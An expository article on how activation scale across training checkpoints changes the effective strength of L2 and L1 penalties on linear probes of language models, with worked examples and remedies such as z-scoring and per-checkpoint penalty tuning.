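# Feature standardization and regularization strength when probing activations of changing scale

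## How the scale of activations changes the force of a fixed penalty

A linear probe is a small linear classifier or regression fitted to the internal state of a neural network while the network's own weights stay fixed. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector often has thousands of coordinates. To find out whether activations carry some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, a researcher collects activations for labelled inputs, fits a probe to predict the label, and tests the probe on inputs held back from the fitting. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to recover the property, but not that the model uses the property. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 to track how separable the classes become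 from layer to layer of an image network (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*).

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during its training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. A researcher who fits the same kind of probe at every checkpoint gets a curve of probe accuracy against training time, and the usual reading of the curve is historical: the property appeared here, sharpened there, faded later. The motive is easy to understand. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, argue that ordinary benchmarks fail to reveal how a model acquires its abilities, and that it is poorly understood when particular linguistic abilities emerge. (Their own tool is the crosscoder, which aligns features across checkpoints, but probe curves answer to the same curiosity.)

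Probes often work differently from one checkpoint to the next because of a detail in how researchers fit them. The historical reading assumes that they work the same way at every checkpoint.

A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred labels can fit chance patterns in its sample. The standard protection is a penalty, a term added to the fitting objective that grows with the size of the weights. The L2 penalty is a coefficient λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is λ times the sum of their absolute values. Linear regression is called ridge regression when it uses an L2 penalty and the lasso when it uses an L1 penalty. Both methods shrink the weights, and the lasso also sets some of them to exactly zero (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). These penalties are separate from the weight decay that developers apply to the model itself during training.

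These penalties depend on the size of the weights, so they also depend on the scale of the inputs (Larsson and Wallin, 2025, *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*). A probe's inputs are activations, and their scale (the root-mean-square size of their coordinates over the probing dataset) can change from one checkpoint to the next.

### The rescaling rule

Take a probe whose score for an activation x is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant, the intercept. Fitting the probe with an L2 penalty means minimizing

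loss(w, b) + λ‖w‖²

where the loss measures the misfit between scores and labels and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Now multiply every activation by the same positive number c and change nothing else. The weights w/c, with the same intercept, give exactly the old scores, because (w/c)·(cx) = w·x. So every probe that was available before is still available, with the same predictions and the same loss. Only the penalty on it differs: the sum of squares of w/c is ‖w‖²/c². Fitting on the rescaled activations with coefficient λ therefore yields the same predictions as fitting on the original activations with coefficient λ/c². With an L1 penalty the sum of absolute values falls by c instead of c², and the coefficient acts like λ/c.

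When activations are c times as large as at a reference scale, a coefficient λ has the same effect as a coefficient of λ/c² for an L2 penalty, or λ/c for an L1 penalty, at the reference scale. This equivalent coefficient is called the effective penalty. If activations grow tenfold between two checkpoints and λ stays fixed, the effective penalty falls by 99% for L2 and 90% for L1.

The formula for ridge regression shows the same rule. Hastie writes the fitted values as a sum over the principal components of the data (the directions along which the data vary). The penalty multiplies the contribution of each component by d²/(d² + λ), where d is the singular value that measures the spread along it. Multiplying the activations by c turns d into cd, and the factor becomes d²/(d² + λ/c²). A component with d² = λ therefore keeps half of its contribution at c = 1, about 1% at c = 0.1 and about 99%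 at c = 10. This change alone is enough to move the curve for a regression probe whose score is the share of variance explained.

The derivation assumes that the intercept is not penalized, which is usually true. An exception is the "liblinear" solver in scikit-learn, a Python library that many researchers use to fit probes. This solver treats the intercept as the weight of an extra, constant feature and penalizes it like the other weights. Rescaling the activations does not rescale the constant feature, so the rule holds only approximately with this solver.

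In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the parameter C is the inverse of the regularization strength. It defaults to 1.0, with an L2 penalty applied by default. Multiplying the activations by c while keeping C fixed has the same effect as multiplying C by c² under an L2 penalty, or by c under an L1 penalty. (The documentation for version 1.10 deprecates C in favour of alpha, which equals 1/C and so follows the same rule as λ.) *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports 7,744 fitted classifiers across two checkpoints, all with C = 1, while the probes in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) use C = 0.01. Other things equal, this difference in C has the same effect under an L2 penalty as a tenfold difference in activation scale. Both papers standardize every coordinate before fitting, so the raw scale no longer affects the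 fit, but the choice of C still does.

The effect of a given λ also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples. Scikit-learn's *Linear Models* gives the library's ridge loss as the sum of squared errors and its lasso loss as half their average. A summed loss grows with the number of examples, but the penalty does not. Scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* describes this problem in cross-validation, where the folds hold fewer examples than the full dataset. Dividing the coefficient for a summed loss by the number of examples n gives the equivalent coefficient for an averaged loss. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses C = 0.01 with 1,600 fitting examples, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 1/(0.01 × 1,600) = 0.0625 on half the sum of squared weights. With 160 examples, the same C would give 0.625. The rescaling rule holds under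 either convention, provided that n is the same at every checkpoint. If n varies, it changes the effective penalty in addition to any change from activation scale.

### What the penalty does to the probe's direction

The penalty can change a classifier's accuracy as well as the length of its weight vector, because it does not shrink every weight in proportion. A classifier's decisions depend on which side of a boundary an activation falls. Halving both w and b leaves that boundary where it was, so proportional shrinkage would not affect accuracy.

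But the shrinkage is not proportional, as the factor d²/(d² + λ) already shows: components with little spread lose the most. A simple model makes the consequence exact. Suppose two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution of activations, the same covariance matrix Σ within each class, and class means that differ by a vector δ. Code the labels as −1 and +1, average the squared error over examples, and assume so many examples that the covariance is known exactly. The ridge solution is then

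w = (Σ + δδᵀ/4 + λI)⁻¹ δ/2

where I is the identity matrix. The term δδᵀ/4 comes from the distance between the two class means. By a standard identity for matrix inverses (the Sherman–Morrison formula) it changes the length of w but not its direction, so the direction is that of (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. On activations multiplied by c it becomes

(Σ + (λ/c²)I)⁻¹ δ.

When λ/c² is far larger than every variance in Σ, the matrix in brackets is almost a multiple of the identity, and the probe points along δ, which makes it the mean-difference probe. Some researchers compute this probe directly, without fitting. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes whose directions are differences between the mean activations of two kinds of context. When λ/c² is close to zero, the direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which gives the discriminant probe, the most accurate linear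 classifier for Gaussian classes of this kind. With a fixed penalty, changing the scale of the activations therefore moves the probe between these two classifiers.

Logistic regression, the more common choice for classification, has the same two limits in this model, though the path between them differs somewhat. Under a very heavy penalty, its weights stay near zero, where the gradient of the logistic loss points along δ. With a vanishing penalty and unlimited Gaussian data, it converges to Σ⁻¹δ. With finite data, some boundary may separate the fitting examples perfectly, which happens easily when coordinates outnumber labels. Unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution, as Hastie notes, and the limit of a vanishing penalty need not be the discriminant direction.

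The effect on accuracy can be calculated for two coordinates that are uncorrelated within each class, with mean differences of 1 and 4, within-class variances of 0.25 and 16, and λ fixed at 1. The first coordinate is more informative because its class means lie two standard deviations apart, and a classifier using it alone would be right about 84% of the time. The second coordinate's means lie only one standard deviation apart, and it would give about 69% accuracy alone, but its raw values are much larger. With the boundary halfway between the class means, the accuracy of a direction w is Φ(w·δ / (2√(wᵀΣw))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

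| Scale c | Effective penalty λ/c² | Weight on coordinate 2 relative to coordinate 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of small c (mean difference) | infinite | 4.00 | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.46 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 80.3% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 86.8% |
| Limit of large c (discriminant) | 0 | 0.0625 | 86.8% |

The activations contain the same information in every row. Undoing the multiplication by c recovers the same data, and the best possible linear classifier scores 86.8% throughout. But c changes how strongly the penalty discourages using the better coordinate. That coordinate takes small values, so it needs a large weight, which a heavy penalty penalizes strongly. At c = 0.1, the fitted probe puts most of its weight on the coordinate with larger values and does barely better than that coordinate alone.

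Accuracy rises from about 72% to 86.5% between c = 0.3 and c = 3, and hardly changes outside that range. Within it, the effective penalty is comparable to the within-class variances, so a rescaling that starts and ends well to one side of the range does little harm. The penalty lowers accuracy in this model only when informative directions differ in variance. If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, for instance, the mean difference and the discriminant direction coincide, and the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy.

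In the same example, scale has a harsher effect under an L1 penalty. The lasso here follows scikit-learn's convention (half the average squared error), with the same ±1 labels and again λ = 1. At c = 0.1, both weights are exactly zero and the probe is at chance. At c = 1, only the large, less informative coordinate has a nonzero weight, and accuracy is 69%. At c = 10, both weights are nonzero and accuracy is about 87%.

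### Late emergence and overfitting

If the scale of a layer grows from 0.1 to 10 during training while the information in it stays the same, the accuracy of the fixed-penalty probe in the example rises from 70% to 87%. The property was there from the start, but the early probes were over-penalized. Readers could easily mistake this rise for the model gradually learning the property. If the scale shrinks over training, the same effect looks like forgetting.

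An L1 penalty is more dangerous because the accuracy curve can stay at chance and then jump. In scikit-learn's demonstration with support vector classifiers (another family of linear classifiers), on 100 synthetic examples with 300 features, a strong L1 penalty sets all the weights to zero and accuracy falls to chance. With an L2 penalty, accuracy does not seem to fall that far, which fits the analysis above, where the heavily penalized L2 probe still points along the mean difference. But this depends on the classes being balanced. When one class is more common, heavy shrinkage makes the intercept dominate the probe's output, so the probe assigns nearly every example to that class. Plain accuracy then falls to that class's share of the examples, even though the probe may still rank the examples well.

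Probes on real language models can also be over-penalized. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge probes on activations of Qwen3-4B to recover how many times a given token occurs in a sequence. After the model's first block, accuracy at first rose as the penalty weakened. The smallest weight norms at which probes reached 50% and 60% held-out accuracy averaged 1,202 and 1,542, and the best accuracy, 67.1%, came at a norm of about 2,341. A fixed penalty coefficient can greatly reduce the accuracy of a probe that needs such large weights, because if the activations shrink tenfold, the same predictions require weights ten times as large.

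At checkpoints with large activations, a fixed λ is effectively a weak penalty, so a probe trained on few labels can overfit. The worked example cannot show this because it assumes the covariance is known exactly. In practice, researchers must estimate the covariance from the labelled sample, and because fitting inverts the matrix, estimation errors do the most damage in directions where the activations vary little. Hastie gives a simulation with 100 examples and 54 features in which the unpenalized coefficients are unbiased but vary widely, and a moderate penalty improves prediction. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports the same problem for probes on BERT, where the gap between fitting loss and test loss widens under weak regularization. A researcher who keeps λ fixed while activations grow may therefore see accuracy fall late in training and mistake this for a loss of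 information.

A fixed penalty can cause both errors in the same curve. The probe stays too close to the mean difference at early checkpoints, where activations are small, and overfits at late checkpoints, where they are large. The curve then rises, peaks and declines even though the property being probed has not changed.

How much a change in effective penalty alters probe accuracy depends on the task. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study spanning 61 checkpoints, median probe accuracy on one layer's activations was 0.653 for an untrained model and already 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. When accuracy is that close to 1, a moderate change in effective penalty has little visible effect. The effect can be much larger for hard properties and small labelled sets, which are also the cases where the timing of a rise in accuracy is most interesting. Scores other than accuracy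 are more sensitive to the penalty, since the cross-entropy of a logistic probe changes with the length of the weight vector even when every decision stays the same.

### Four ways of dealing with changing scale

Researchers can leave the activations raw and choose a new penalty at every checkpoint by testing a range of coefficients on validation data. They can also z-score the activations and use the same penalty at every checkpoint. Z-scoring subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the probe's fitting data. Another option is to apply layer normalization before the probe, which centres each activation vector and divides it by its own standard deviation across coordinates. Researchers can also whiten the activations with a linear map that gives every coordinate unit variance and removes correlations between coordinates, or compute the discriminant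 direction directly.

Z-scoring, layer normalization, whitening and tuning λ can all handle a single common factor c. The first three cancel c before the penalty is applied (apart from the small constants that software adds to avoid division by zero), and a tuned λ can absorb it if the range of candidates is wide enough. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), 45 of the 120 selected fits were at an edge of the range, even though the candidates for C ran from 0.0001 to 100. If c were the only problem, simpler methods would be enough. One is global rescaling, which divides all the activations of a layer and checkpoint by one number, such as their root-mean-square size. Another, which Shaffy and colleagues use to compare layers of different scale, expresses λ as a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance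 matrix. That eigenvalue grows as c², so scaling λ with it cancels the effect of c.

Real activations seldom differ in scale by one common factor. Theodoridis and colleagues found that the variances of individual coordinates differ substantially from layer to layer of the vision-language models they probed, and gave this as their reason for z-scoring activations, which most earlier work had left raw. When some coordinates or tokens grow more than others, no single number c describes the change, and the four treatments are no longer interchangeable. Z-scoring puts a coordinate with tiny variance on the same scale as one with a huge variance. Layer normalization discards the length of each centred vector, along with any information it carried. Whitening equalizes directions as well as coordinates, which requires estimating a full covariance matrix. Tuning on raw activations keeps all the differences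 in scale between coordinates and adjusts only the overall strength of the penalty.

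## How activation scale changes while a model trains

A fixed regularization penalty distorts a curve of probe accuracy over training only if the scale of the activations also changes. How much the scale changes in real models has to be measured, and the measurements are easy to misread because "activation magnitude" can mean several quantities, which sometimes change in opposite directions.

### What researchers measure

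Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each block computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. Probes often read the residual stream just after a block.

The parameter norm measures the size of the model's weights, not its activations. The typical size of an activation is the RMS, or the median absolute value, of its coordinates. The maximum is the largest coordinate. The spread over directions is how evenly the variance is distributed across directions, regardless of the total variance.

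Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens with 1,000 coordinates each, all of size 1, and then one coordinate of one token grows to 1,000. The median stays at 1, and the maximum rises to 1,000. The RMS rises from 1 to about 1.41, because the square of that one coordinate is about as large as the sum of all the other squares.

Coordinates this extreme are common. A massive activation is usually defined as a coordinate larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same token. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in 20 of the 24 checkpoints in their main analysis. They usually occur at the first token of a text or at a delimiter such as a full stop. The reason involves attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so when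 no earlier token is useful, the surplus weight goes to an uninformative token, called the attention sink. If a probing dataset includes sink tokens, a few of their coordinates may determine most of its RMS.

### Typical size in one training run

In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill (2024) ran 500 documents through successive checkpoints of the institute's open OLMo 7B 0724 model and recorded the norm of the activations at each layer. The norm tended to fall during training, except in the final layer, where it levelled off. Merrill describes the decline as a decay to near zero, strongest in the early layers.

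A few coordinates grew in the meantime. In the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the first block, ten coordinates ended up outside the full range of values at initialization. The pattern is similar but weaker in other early layers, and each layer past layer 12 has at most one such coordinate.

As the activation scale shrinks, a fixed λ effectively penalizes the probe more heavily at later checkpoints, especially in early layers. This can look like forgetting. These results come from one training run of one model, and other models may not show the same pattern.

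### Weight decay and the rise and fall of scale

A controlled experiment shows that model weight decay is one cause of such declines. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a small transformer of 51 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens. From a checkpoint near the peak of its activation scale, they continued training with and without weight decay, with the same data order and accumulated optimizer state. The median coordinate kept growing without weight decay. When weight decay was applied, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual schedule, in which the learning rate also decays. At a constant learning rate, only weight decay differed between the runs, which supports the claim that it caused the decline.

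They then repeated the continuation with four strengths of weight decay, from 0.05 to 0.4, and tracked the largest coordinate. With stronger decay, it peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak height was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so doubling the coefficient lowers the peak by about 29%. Without weight decay, no peak appeared within the observation window.

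Their explanation is a balance between growth and shrinkage. Let m be the size of the coordinate, and assume that it is proportional to the norm of the weights that write it into the residual stream. Each optimizer step enlarges these weights, at a rate that falls as the coordinate grows, say a/m. Weight decay shrinks them at a rate km, where k is the decay coefficient. Growth stops when

a/m = km, or m = √(a/k).

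The form a/m comes from fitting the measured peaks, so the square-root law for the peak is not an independent test of the model. Growth before the peak gives some separate support, because the norm of the writing weights rose with the square root of time, which is the growth expected from a rate of a/m before decay matters.

The intervention used only the 51-million-parameter model. In Pythia-410m, a larger model, the RMS of the sink token also peaks and declines, but nobody intervened on its training. The experiment's median is also taken over the coordinates of the sink token, which many probes never use. If ordinary tokens shrank by the same 11% or 18%, the effective L2 penalty would rise by 26% or 49%. These increases are small compared with the changes that affected accuracy in the earlier worked example, where most of the effect required a tenfold change in scale. However, these figures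 cover 8,000 steps after a near-peak checkpoint and leave out the whole rise from initialization.

### The largest coordinates

Pythia is a family of open models with about 150 public checkpoints each, which makes it a favourite for studies of training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each layer's ratio r at training step t with

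r(t) = A e^(−κx) log x + K, where x = τt + t₀.

Here A sets the height of the curve, κ the rate of decay, τ and t₀ the time axis, and K the level that the curve approaches. A few shallow and deep layers peak within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then decline, while middle layers keep rising until training ends. The fit explains 98.4% of the variance on average over 188 layers, but the formula has five free parameters per layer and no derivation, and the data come from ten input sequences and one model family.

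The ratio can rise even while activations shrink. If the largest coordinate falls by 10% and the median by 20%, the ratio rises by 12.5%. In the fifth layer of their small model, McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio climb steadily to about 400, although the largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The rising curves for Pythia's middle layers are therefore compatible with a growing, constant or shrinking scale.

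*Basic facts about language models during training*, an earlier study by the AI safety company Conjecture, plotted the largest activation values in small Pythia models over training. These values rose rapidly, peaked and then slowly declined. In the larger model, the peak came later and the decline was gentler. The first few blocks had no large outliers at any point, and in the final layer the largest values fell almost back to baseline by the end of training.

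Chen and colleagues found that the maximum activation grew without declining in Ling-mini, an open model with checkpoints from much later in training. Measured over about 19.5 million tokens of text, the maximum was 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens, then 9,024, 9,600 and finally 10,240 after 20 trillion, a 1.34-fold increase. The last two steps are 6–7% each. They could be noise, because the maximum varied by as much as 10% (as a coefficient of variation) when the researchers remeasured four other models on random subsets of 1,000 texts. The overall increase is too large to be explained that way. The typical activation may not have grown with the maximum. The median coordinate of the token with the reported peak was 3.59 at the first checkpoint and 1.32 at the last, although the peak may sit at different tokens or layers in the two.

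Activation scale can also change after pretraining. In the same survey, the maximum in Qwen2.5-32B is 30,848 for the base model and 22,144 for the instruction-tuned model, but the maximum in the 1.5B model is the same for both versions. Comparing probes before and after post-training therefore carries the same risk as comparing them across pretraining checkpoints.

### Why parameter norms are a poor substitute

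Parameter norms are easier to compute than activations because they need no data, and researchers studied them earlier. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model, and found that its parameter norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The norm also grew in all the smaller transformers they trained themselves. But Merrill found that the parameter norm of OLMo 7B 0724 fell throughout training. He suggests that differences in weight decay, learning rate schedule, optimizer or model size may explain the disagreement.

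Parameters and activations happened to shrink together in OLMo, but neither the T5 trend nor the OLMo trend determines the scale of activations in general. The size of a layer's output Wz depends on the sizes of the weight matrix W and the input z, and on how W is oriented relative to z. If z points along directions that W amplifies, the output is large, and training tends to produce this alignment. In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) trained a three-layer linear network and tracked the size of each layer's output. It grew for the network's real inputs but not significantly for random vectors of the same length, so larger weights alone could not have caused the growth. The network is a toy with 100 coordinates per layer. In their theory, the growth also requires wide layers, which they expect most practical models to have.

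Alignment can also weaken. In the 51-million-parameter model of McClendon and colleagues, the norm of the weights that write the massive activation rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined. The ratio of activation to weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which puts the activation itself about 19% lower. Anyone who inferred activation scale from those weights would have got the direction wrong. (This complicates the role of weight decay too: it causes the decline in overall scale, but not simply by shrinking the weights, and the researchers do not know why the ratio falls.)

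### Where the model normalizes

How much the scale can drift depends on where the model applies its own layer normalization. This layer centres and divides as already described, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. After the division, the RMS is exactly 1, and no coordinate of a vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1). After the gains and biases, the RMS is at most the largest absolute gain plus the RMS of the biases.

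A post-layer-norm model normalizes the sum of the residual stream and the block's update:

h_new = Norm(h + F(h)).

Here h is the residual stream for one token and F is the block's computation. The bound above holds for every activation the block outputs, however large the other weights become. It can still change during training because the gains and biases are learned.

A pre-layer-norm model normalizes only what the block reads:

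h_new = h + F(Norm(h)).

Nothing resets the residual stream between blocks, so their updates accumulate. The activations have a limit for any given set of weights, but that limit changes as training changes the weights that write to the residual stream. The scale also has little effect on what the model computes. If the input embeddings and everything the blocks add to the residual stream are multiplied by c, every activation in the stream is multiplied by c, but the blocks read the same normalized vectors and a final normalization removes c before the output. (This assumes that the model has a separate output matrix, as Pythia does, and ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero.) Two models can therefore make identical predictions with residual streams of very different scale. The scale does affect training, because the gradient that passes back through the normalization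 shrinks as the RMS grows.

The names of these designs can be misleading. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) contrasts the pre-layer normalization of Pythia and GPT-2 with the "post-normalization" of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.

OLMo-2 normalizes later than Pythia, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* states, but its residual stream stays unnormalized. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explains that OLMo-2 normalizes the output of attention before adding it to the stream. This limits the size of each update but, unlike true post-layer normalization, does not limit the size of the sum.

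### Spread over directions

Even if the RMS stayed constant, training could redistribute the variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with an effective rank. They took the final-layer activation at the last token of many texts, computed the covariance matrix, and turned its eigenvalues into shares p₁, p₂, … of the total variance. The effective rank is

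exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The measure equals k when the variance is split equally among k directions, and approaches 1 when one direction accounts for nearly all of it. Multiplying all activations by c does not change each direction's share of the variance, so the measure does not depend on overall scale.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints, the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed during learning-rate warmup, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted as variance concentrated in the dominant directions. Intermediate layers showed the same sequence. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

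In fully trained models, activation variance is spread unevenly across directions. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a related measure, the participation ratio, to the variation among tokens within a document, after removing the first few tokens and others with very large norms. Across eight trained models with 1,536 to 5,120 coordinates, the typical value in the later layers was about 117 effective directions. Most directions therefore have little variance, and a probe penalty suppresses those first.

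These low-variance directions also change during training. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports the ratio of the smallest singular value of Pythia-1B's residual stream after the last block to that of the embeddings. It rose from about 12 at the first step to 299 at step 50,000, then settled near 206. This ratio doesn't give the absolute scale of those directions.

### What one number can undo

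The effect of a scale change on a probe depends on whether the change multiplies all activations by a common factor or differs across coordinates or directions. As an example, a ridge probe with an averaged loss and λ = 0.5 is trained on two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The penalty shrinks the contribution of a principal component with variance v to v/(v + λ) of its unpenalized value. The table shows three ways training could change these activations without destroying any linear information.

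| Change | Variances of the coordinates | Correlation | Shares left by the penalty | Simplest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0 | 67% and 67% | none needed |
| Common factor of 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 89% and 89% | global rescaling |
| Coordinate-specific | 1.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 79% and 17% | z-scoring |
| Correlation | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 79% and 17% | whitening |

In the last two rows the RMS is still 1, so global rescaling changes nothing. A different λ raises or lowers both shares but cannot make them equal again. Z-scoring corrects the coordinate-specific change but not the correlation, because the correlated coordinates already have unit variance.

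During real training, different coordinates change scale by different factors. In the fifth layer of McClendon and colleagues' small model, 382 of 398 sizeable coordinates at the sink token rose and then declined, but they peaked at different times. Larger ones tended to peak later, though the trend was noisy. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. Which coordinates become largest depends partly on chance, since three training runs of that model with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. These measurements describe sink tokens, and excluding them avoids the most extreme cases. But OLMo's shrinking activations and growing outliers also suggest coordinate-specific change.

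A common factor cannot change the effective rank, so it cannot fully explain the effective-rank phases. The phases do not show whether z-scoring would be enough, because different changes can have the same effect on effective rank. In the table, the coordinate-specific change and the correlation produce the same eigenvalues, so both lower the effective rank from 2 to 1.22. A researcher has to compare the coordinates' standard deviations and correlations across checkpoints to tell the two apart.

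## The case for raw activations with a penalty tuned at every checkpoint

Researchers using this method train probes on raw activations and use validation data to choose the penalty coefficient separately at every checkpoint and layer. A direction with large variance needs only small weights to change the probe's score, so an L2 penalty on raw activations favours properties that lie along such directions. Keeping this preference helps a probe with few labels if trained models tend to store properties along those directions, and hurts it if they don't.

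### Why tuning cancels a common change of scale

By the rescaling rule, multiplying the activations by c and the penalty coefficient by c² leaves a probe's predictions unchanged. Suppose a researcher tries the coefficients λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ at one checkpoint, and c²λ₁, c²λ₂, …, c²λₖ at a later checkpoint where every activation is c times as large. The two sets of probes make identical predictions and get the same validation scores, so the researcher selects the corresponding coefficient at each checkpoint and test accuracy stays the same.

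If the RMS grows tenfold, the best L2 coefficient therefore grows a hundredfold and the best L1 coefficient grows tenfold. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the best C falls by the same factors. In the earlier two-coordinate example, accuracy was 70.4% with λ fixed at 1 and c at 0.1. Lowering λ to 0.0001 at the same c reduces the effective penalty to 0.01 and raises accuracy to 86.8%.

If the search range is fixed, the cancellation works only while the best value of λ stays inside it. A range that covers six factors of ten, with the best value in the middle at the first checkpoint, leaves three on each side, so the activations can grow or shrink about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000) before the best value leaves the range. The spacing of the candidates also matters a little. If neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of ten, the nearest one can be off from the best value by a factor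 of about 3.2, and this error changes as the scale drifts.

Tuning a single penalty cannot undo scale changes that differ between coordinates. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1.9 and 0.1, λ = 0.5 leaves 79% of the first coordinate's contribution and 17% of the second's. Lowering λ to 0.05 raises these to 97% and 67%, so the first is hardly penalized. This is harmless with two coordinates, but with thousands, a penalty that shrinks one low-variance direction only slightly shrinks every higher-variance direction even less, and a probe with few labels starts to overfit. The penalty chosen by validation is the best compromise available, but it can still give a worse result than z-scoring.

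### Setting up the search

A researcher can make the search range follow the activation scale by writing the penalty coefficient as λ = κs², where s² is the mean squared activation and κ is a dimensionless number, and trying the same values of κ at every checkpoint. It is better to subtract each coordinate's mean before computing s², because a large constant offset would inflate s² without affecting the fit if the probe has an unpenalized intercept. It is also better to compute s² from only the tokens the probe uses. Otherwise, a few massive activations at sink tokens could dominate s² even when the probe excludes those tokens.

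The range for κ has to be wide. The variances along the principal components add up to the number of coordinates times s². In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a single dominant direction could therefore have a variance close to 4,096s², and a penalty must exceed that to be heavy in every direction. Powers of ten from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ are a reasonable starting range. If the loss is an average over n fitting examples and λ multiplies half the sum of squared weights, the matching setting in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* is C = 1/(nκs²).

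The labelled examples need to be split into three parts, for fitting the probe, choosing κ and measuring the accuracy to report. The winning candidate's validation score tends to be too high to report because the candidate was chosen partly by luck. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, used about 64% of the examples for fitting, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated the procedure over five random splits. After choosing λ, they refitted the probe on the first two parts together and multiplied λ by 0.8, the ratio of the old sample size to the new. (With scikit-learn's summed loss, keeping C unchanged does the same thing.) Each example should stay in the same part at every checkpoint, so that a difference between two checkpoints cannot come from a different draw of examples.

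The selected penalty is often the largest or smallest candidate, in which case the best value may lie outside the range tested. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* studies neural networks that encode EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) to detect epileptic seizures. In 45 of its 120 logistic-regression fits, the selected penalty was at an edge of the range, 39 times the strongest and 6 times the weakest. The researchers had fixed the range in advance and did not widen it.

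Choosing a penalty at the edge of the search range doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy suffered. Under a very heavy penalty, a logistic probe points along the difference between the class means, and increasing the penalty further barely changes how it ranks the examples. The EEG study scored probes by ranking and broke ties in favour of the stronger penalty, so some of the 39 edge selections may have occurred where the score had stopped changing. A sensible rule is to widen the range until the best value falls inside it or the validation score levels off.

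Searches over several settings are more likely to select a value at the edge of the search range. In the same study, the researchers also trained probes by gradient descent with 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. After they widened this search, 864 of 1,010 selected probes were still at an edge, compared with 944 before. This total overstates the problem, because 18 of the 30 combinations lie on the edge of the six-by-five grid, and one edge is a weight decay of zero, which cannot be lowered. The 428 selections at the largest learning rate are more worrying, since the researchers could have tried a larger rate.

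A study that tunes its penalty should report the chosen κ and the number of edge selections alongside the accuracy curve. If λ rises a hundredfold over training while κ stays level, a common change of scale explains the entire rise in λ. If κ changes, the shape of the activations or the difficulty of the task has changed too.

### What tuning changes in practice

Gao and colleagues provide the largest direct comparison of tuned and fixed penalties. They fitted L2-penalized logistic probes to every layer of six instruction-tuned language models on six two-class datasets. They chose λ separately for each model, layer and dataset, and also ran the procedure with λ fixed at one over the number of fitting examples, equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. They z-scored the activations instead of using them raw, and they compared finished models instead of checkpoints.

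Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers. The gain depended heavily on the task. On a dataset of statements about cities, it ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points across the six models. On HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, it ranged from 2.2 to 7.7 points.

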